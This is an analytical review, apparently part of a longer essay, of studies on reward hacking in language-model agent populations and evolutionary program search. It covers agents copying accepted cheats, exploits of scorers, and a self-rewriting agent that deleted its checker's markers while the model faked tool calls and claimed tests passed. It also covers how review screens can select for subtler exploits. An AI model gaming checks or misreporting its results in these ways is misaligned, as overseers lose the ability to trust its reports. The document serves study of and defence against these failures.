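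Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before acceptance. Despite the warning, 82% of agents cheated when the cheat had already been accepted, compared with 20% when it had no label.

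Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On one problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

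The planted cheater can't have caused all of the cheating. It had six neighbours, and each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, so direct exposure could explain cheating by at most 3% of them in the first round. Seeing other agents fail honestly may explain part of the rest. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures and no cheats, compared with none who saw an empty record. Cheating also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem was a cheat. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and language models made the final judgement on which submissions were cheats.

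### Why copying a cheat is not selection

Selection requires some variants to leave more copies than others, which did not happen in Vaid's networks. The same 191 agents stayed in the same positions throughout, with the same weights and instructions, but some of them changed their behavior.

The Price equation makes the difference exact if we treat each agent as a group of one and set x to 1 for an agent that cheats and 0 for one that doesn't. In the networks, every agent leaves one successor, so the selection term is zero and the whole rise from 11% to 30% comes from the second term, the change within groups. The rewriting bias in the donor game is also part of the second term. Pilgrim and colleagues measured this term in their neutral runs by making the number of successors independent of behaviour.

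Imitation can produce selection if agents prefer to copy whoever does best. Among the 512 users, a type with a higher payoff gains more followers. At β = 0, users would still copy one another, but the mix of types would change only through chance and mutation.

Vaid's teams are a mixed case. There was no selection among agents, but there was selection among methods of solving a problem, if those methods are counted as the variants. Every cheat was labeled accepted and every honest solution rejected, and agents were more likely to copy accepted work, so the cheating method left more copies because of its score.

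### How the two could combine

Imitation can spread an exploit much faster than selection. Under the 25% rule, a top-ranked exploit needs six rounds to take over a PBT population of 32. If the agents could read a shared record and responded to it as Luna did, about 30 of them would be using the exploit after one round.

Imitation might then weaken selection, because agents that all cheat get similar scores. It could also strengthen it if some variants copy a cheat more readily than others. Suppose half of a population of users runs Luna and half runs Claude Opus 5.5, and they judge the models by how often they pass the visible tests in Vaid's problems. Opus never passes. Luna passes 44% of the time with no accepted cheat in view and 96% with one. Under the copying rule of Willis and colleagues with β = 1, Luna's share would rise in one generation from 50% to about 55% without the cheat in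 view and to 61% with it. Seeing the cheat would immediately change what Luna's agents do, and the resulting scores would lead more users to choose Luna.

A cheat learned by example could also pass to later agents. If a system adds accepted work to a memory that new agents inherit, or trains later models on that work, the behaviour may survive after the original record is gone. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting misalignment.

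### Telling them apart

An experiment could separate selection from imitation by varying what agents see and how the system replaces them.

| | Replace the lowest scorers | Replace agents at random |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see one another's work | Selection and imitation | Imitation without selection among agents |
| Agents work in isolation | Selection | Neither |

Rewriting bias and chance could affect all four versions, and the bottom-right one measures them. Pilgrim and colleagues ran versions close to the two in the bottom row, while Vaid varied what agents saw and replaced none of them. By running all four, a researcher could also check whether replacing low scorers increases cheating more when agents share their work, which would mean that selection and imitation reinforce each other.

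Records of descent also help distinguish selection from imitation. A cheat that spreads by selection should be concentrated among the descendants of a few agents, as short answers were in the token market, whereas one that spreads by imitation should appear in many unrelated lineages soon after agents in those lineages see it. This evidence is weaker if related agents also share a team or a record, because they would then see, and could copy, the same cheats.

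A more direct test is to remove the shared record, start fresh copies of the agents and give them a new problem. Cheating should persist if selection has favoured prompts or weights that produce it, and fade if the agents were only following an example. In Vaid's version of this test, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

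## Scorer exploits in evolutionary search with language models

The cheats in Vaid's experiments depended on a fault that Vaid had built into the tests. Searches run for other purposes can also contain exploits, and researchers can look for them afterwards in the logs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) reviewed 600 logged runs to compare how many tokens different search methods used, and also checked whether the winning programs had done their tasks.

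The runs covered five tasks and three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve), with 40 runs for each combination. In each run, the language model GPT-5 mini wrote about 200 programs, one after another. Each prompt contained the program to be edited and some others from the archive.

### A schedule with three transactions

One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest possible throughput. The top-scoring program scheduled only three of them and scored 21,277, while the best complete schedules scored around 4,400. The scorer presumably measured how quickly the schedule finished without counting the transactions in it.

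In the worst run, the top 69 programs had different code but all used this exploit, and more than a third of the programs in the run had the exploit's score. This is about as close to takeover as a search with an archive can come, because the exploit filled the top of the ranking, where these methods look for good parents.

Oved and colleagues say that selection spread the exploit, but they do not trace which programs descended from which. Some of the 69 may not have inherited it from their parents. The prompts included other archived programs, so the model could have copied the exploit from one of them while editing a parent that lacked it. That would be closer to the imitation in Vaid's teams than to inheritance.

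Exploits of this kind won only three of the 120 scheduling runs, but in those three they filled the whole upper part of the archive, and Oved and colleagues had to drop the runs from their corrected results.

Choosing the best result from many runs, which researchers often do to guard against bad luck, makes a rare exploit much more likely to be selected. If each run has a 2.5% chance of producing an exploit, and exploits always outscore legitimate programs, then an exploit will be selected 22% of the time from 10 runs and 64% of the time from 40.

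### What the other scorers accepted

Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The table counts the runs whose best program did this or misreported its result.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs with such a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Network planning | No data delivered | 2 of 113 |
| Network planning | False prices | 2 of 113 |
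| Language-model server | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The network task was to find a cheap way to send data to several destinations. The scorer calculated the cost from network data that the program submitted with its plan, not from the network in the task. A program could therefore deliver all the data and be scored at a fraction of the real cost. Rerunning the program didn't reveal the exploit, because it submitted the same false prices again. Oved and colleagues caught it only by comparing the submitted network with the one in the task.

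The server exploit was the most common, but it never affected the published comparison. The logs already recorded the share of requests each program answered, so the researchers could exclude programs that left most of them unanswered. Without that check, an exploit would have won overall under all three methods.

The last two tasks are geometry problems, and their scorers check that a solution is valid before scoring it. None of the winners in those 240 runs was an exploit.

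Removing the exploits changed which search method looked best. Oved and colleagues compared each method with independent sampling, in which the model writes every program from the task description alone, with no archive to build on. Sampling uses fewer tokens per attempt, so the same number of tokens produces about six times as many programs. Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best schedule scored 5.06 times as much as the best sampled one. After the audit, the ratio was 1.02, slightly below EvoX's 1.04. On the network task, EvoX's ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05.

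Evolution's corrected advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. The other three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the advantage was 23% to 28%. These larger gains are unlikely to come from exploits like the ones above, because the Heilbronn scorer checks the solutions.

Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and retested a program only if its score would have beaten the best valid one so far. This took about six tests per run, instead of the 200 needed to retest every program.

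They also repeated the three tasks with vulnerable scorers using another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It produced no scheduling exploits among 118 winners, though three winners on the network task misreported their prices. The difference in scheduling exploits may reflect a difference between the models, but it could be luck. If both models were equally prone to the exploit, all three cases would still come from the same model about a quarter of the time.

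### An agent that removed its checker's markers

In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, an exploit targeted the evidence used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues usually ran the system on programming tasks, but here they asked it to fix a fault in the underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its prompt became very long, the model sometimes wrote what looked like a tool call and its result without using any tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

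To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code wrote special markers in the log whenever a tool ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn one point per task for avoiding this and a second for using real tools whenever it called the model. Its fitness was its average score over three tasks.

Two agents stood out in a run of 150 iterations:

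- Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the way the system logged tool use, and later versions tried several fixes, such as deleting a supposed tool result from the text if no tool had run.
- Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second one removed the markers, although the instructions said to leave them alone, so the checker had nothing to find. The model could go on inventing tool calls.

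The difference between the two scores equals one point on one of the three tasks. The honest lineage had made real progress, but the exploit got a higher score with much less work. A search that returned its top scorer would have returned agent 114.

A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, so it isn't clear that the model was trying to evade the check, though its intent doesn't affect selection.

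Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents. They report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible, but give no rates for either case. Hiding the functions could not protect the markers, because the agents could edit the code that contained them. A safer design would have recorded real tool calls outside the agents' code.

Agent 114 appeared late in the run, so the exploit had little time to spread. The case is good evidence that an exploit can reach the top of an archive, but it adds little to what the scheduling runs show about takeover.

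### What AlphaEvolve's users found

AlphaEvolve doesn't let programs modify their evaluator, but programs have still exploited it. For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who used the system for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. They interviewed the mathematicians and examined their messages and experiment records.

Reward hacking was a frequent problem. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". One program defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length, so an evaluator that checked the length would get whatever value the program set. Programs could also get a high score by returning a value of an unexpected type.

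The interface had two safeguards. Before a search began, a separate AI reviewer checked the problem description and evaluator for known loopholes. A short test also let users see how their evaluator behaved. Bäuerle and colleagues consider the reviewer effective against common exploits, but new ones still emerged during the searches. New exploits are hard to avoid when a language model writes the variants, because the reviewer looks for known loopholes while the search may try thousands of programs against the evaluator.

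Users therefore started with short runs, watched what happened and closed any loophole before trying again. They looked at pictures and at the mathematical objects the programs had produced, and rarely read the programs themselves, which could be over 1,000 lines long. Inspecting the output can reveal a false result that the score hides, if the user knows what a valid result should look like.

Stopping a run removes the exploit and its descendants, so later searches can't inherit it. But unless the user also fixes the evaluator, the language model can find the same exploit again in a new run.

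Bäuerle and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaEvolve, so they had little incentive to exaggerate its failures. Their account is good evidence that experienced users encounter exploits. However, it doesn't report how often exploits occur, and many of the 2,300 experiments were slightly altered versions of earlier ones.

### Improvements that survived a different test

Evolutionary search can also produce improvements without exploiting the scorer. One way to check for an exploit is to test the winning candidate on an evaluation that wasn't used in selection. An exploit that depends on one scorer's mistakes should usually fail that test.

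Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents from their main experiments on a benchmark other than the one used to select them. An agent selected for its performance on SWE-bench, a set of Python programming tasks, solved 28.9% of the tasks on another benchmark, Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the agent that started the search. An agent selected on Polyglot solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The first improvement in particular is hard to explain as an exploit of SWE-bench's scorer.

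In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search started from an existing design, the attention probe, and scored designs by their false alarms and missed attacks.

The search found a design that beat the baseline probes on separate test data. The new design did about as well as an ordinary attention probe on a range of other classification tasks with a different language model. The improvement therefore carried over to new examples, but it seems to have been specific to the original problem. Such specialisation can look like reward gaming if the designer hoped for a generally better probe, although the program did what the scorer was meant to reward.

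### A lineage that exploited scorers less

In one case, agents became less prone to exploit scorers as selection went on. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites an AI research agent. The agent improves code for tasks such as training a machine-learning model. The agent works from a public score, but the outer loop that selects among agents uses a private score based on data the agent never sees.

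In an eight-day run, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, each of which beat the best private score so far. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the starting agent and two of its successors on speeding up GPU kernels, small programs that run a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. This kind of task had not been used in selection.

The agents could see only how fast a kernel ran by itself. The researchers then ran the same kernel in a program that trained a neural network. They counted the result as reward hacking if the kernel had seemed more than 2% faster but lost over half its speedup during training, or crashed. Each agent faced 38 combinations of kernel and training program.

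| Agent | Rate of reward hacking | Approximate number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 of 38 |
| Accepted at step 47 | 39% | 15 of 38 |
| Accepted at step 85 | 32% | 12 of 38 |
| Agent built by human engineers | 39% | 15 of 38 |

The total fall is nine cases, and the last step accounts for only three of them. If the 38 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the total fall would run from about 2 to 45 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because a kernel that behaves badly in one training program may do so in another. The table also follows a single lineage, and the published rates don't cover the two other runs in which AIDE² made progress.

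Selection on private scores is one possible explanation. If an agent raises its public score by a trick that fails on the private data, the trick does not help it get selected in the outer loop. Over several rounds, this could favour agents that look for improvements that also work on other data. It would also explain how selection could reduce hacking on a new type of task without measuring hacking directly.

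A simpler possible explanation is that the final agent added an instruction to every request for code, stating that private data would determine the score and that robust solutions were preferable. One sentence had a large effect on cheating in Vaid's experiments, so this instruction could matter a lot. The final agent's rule for avoiding solutions that scored high by luck can't explain the fall. When the researchers replayed the rule on the agent's other test runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

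The measure mixes reward hacking with poor engineering. A kernel that crashes in training counts as a hack even if the agent made an honest mistake, so a more careful agent would have a lower rate. If an agent failed to speed up a kernel, the measure could not count it as hacking on that kernel. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the rates don't identify which rewrites made the difference.

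One other change is harder to classify. A private scoring script failed on all its test cases if any one of them failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair looks legitimate, but it would probably also have raised the agent's private score, so selection would have favored it. An agent that can repair its scorer may also be able to make harmful changes to it.

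### Barring flagged programs from parenthood

If an exploit does damage mainly by leaving descendants, one remedy is to stop it from becoming a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a search system that does this with a second AI agent. After the evaluator scores a program, the second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper excludes flagged programs from the pool of parents.

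Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on a circle-packing problem, in which 26 circles must fit inside a square without overlapping. The score is the sum of their radii, and the best previous results were around 2.635. Without screening, the stronger of two language models produced programs that scored over ten billion.

The table shows the best valid score from two runs in each condition. In the runs without screening, Ishibashi and colleagues removed every score above 3 afterwards. In half the conditions, the agents that wrote programs could also search a database of earlier attempts.

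| Model | Access to earlier attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with screening | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

With screening, the stronger model's best valid score was the same in one condition and lower in the other, so Ishibashi and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that screening improved that model's results. The weaker model did worse with screening in both conditions, and it could not have benefited because the reviewer never flagged any of its programs.

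Screening leaves fewer tokens for the search because the reviewer uses some of them. With the same token budget, the stronger model wrote about a quarter fewer programs when screening was on. Two runs per condition are too few to measure a small effect in either direction.

The runs without screening did surprisingly well, given that their populations included programs scoring ten billion points. Vesper keeps five separate groups, or islands, of up to five programs each. It draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of programs by score, which is one program on a full island. After every 50 new programs, it also copies top programs to neighbouring islands. An exploit could therefore reach every island after two rounds of copying and supply most of the parents from then on.

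Timing is a likely explanation. The stronger model matched the best previous results after using about 10% of its token budget. If valid solutions of that quality appeared before the exploits took over, removing the exploits could do little to improve the final result. Screening might help more on problems where valid solutions keep improving for longer. For example, in the three scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues had to drop, an exploit occupied the upper archive, and preventing its selection as a parent might have left room for complete schedules.

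Screening also can't stop the language model from writing new exploits. In the runs with screening, flagged programs left no descendants, yet the stronger model still wrote an average of 92 flagged programs per run when agents could read about earlier attempts, and 26 in the other condition. The model must have written most of these as new changes to programs that had passed. Reading about earlier attempts might have suggested exploits to the agents, but two runs are weak evidence for this.

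Exploits also depend on how the evaluator works. Oved and colleagues found none among 120 winners in the circle-packing runs they checked. Their evaluator validated the solutions, and GPT-5 mini wrote programs without the broad file access that Vesper gives its agents. The models and search methods also differed, so the comparison can't identify the cause. But an evaluator that rejects impossible solutions would catch a packing with a score of ten billion before any reviewer had to read the code.

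### Selection for exploits that the reviewer misses

A more basic objection to screening is that it changes which exploits selection favours. A program that uses an exploit to get a high score must now also convince the reviewer. If it does, it becomes a parent, and its descendants tend to inherit whatever made the reviewer accept it. Ofria's replication test in Avida had the same weakness.

Even a very accurate reviewer may let an exploit through. Suppose a run produces 93 exploits and the reviewer has a 99% chance of catching each one. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 61%. With a 95% chance of catching each one, it is almost certain to miss at least one. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, since many exploits use the same trick, and the reviewer may catch or miss all of those depending on whether it recognises the trick.

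This did not visibly happen in Vesper. In the eight runs with screening, the system never accepted a program with an impossibly high score. Its reviewer used the weaker of the two models, so a less capable model could at least catch obvious exploits by a stronger one. But Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many legitimate programs it flagged.

The exploits that screening missed would probably have looked more plausible. In the network task, for example, the program with false prices did deliver the data, and it scored only slightly better than honest programs. A reviewer looking for absurd scores or missing output would have passed it. Screening could therefore leave a population with fewer exploits, but the remaining ones would be harder to find.

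A designer can reduce this risk by keeping a final audit out of the search. If the audit doesn't influence which programs become parents, selection can't favour programs because they pass it. The audit may still miss an exploit, but the search won't have adapted to the exploits it misses. The audit loses some of this independence once the designer uses its results to change the reviewer and runs the search again.

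### Which searches get written up

Published accounts are a poor guide to how often exploits occur. Researchers have little reason to mention that a search produced no exploits, but a program that schedules only three of 300 transactions makes a memorable example. Even a mild preference for reporting such examples could skew the apparent rate.

Suppose exploits win 25 out of 1,000 searches. If researchers write about half of those exploits, but report checking for exploits and finding none in only 1% of the other searches, there will be about 12 accounts of exploits and 10 of clean searches. More than half of the accounts would describe exploits, although exploits won only 2.5% of the searches.

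There is also a bias in the other direction, because unnoticed exploits go unreported. Without the audit by Oved and colleagues, the scheduling result would have looked like a fivefold improvement from a better search method. Exploits that produce smaller gains are easier to miss and may remain in the literature as genuine results.

A useful exploit rate requires counts of both the runs checked and the runs in which an exploit won. Bäuerle and colleagues report many experiments but no count of exploits, while Zhang and colleagues describe one exploit in detail. Ishibashi and colleagues count flagged programs, but from only two runs per condition and with a reviewer whose accuracy is unknown.

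Oved and colleagues give both numbers, including for the tasks where they found nothing. Their rates range from zero on the two geometry problems to 18% on the server task, although the language model and the three search methods were the same. Much of that variation probably comes from the scorers, so an average over the five tasks would not predict how often exploits would win with a different scorer.
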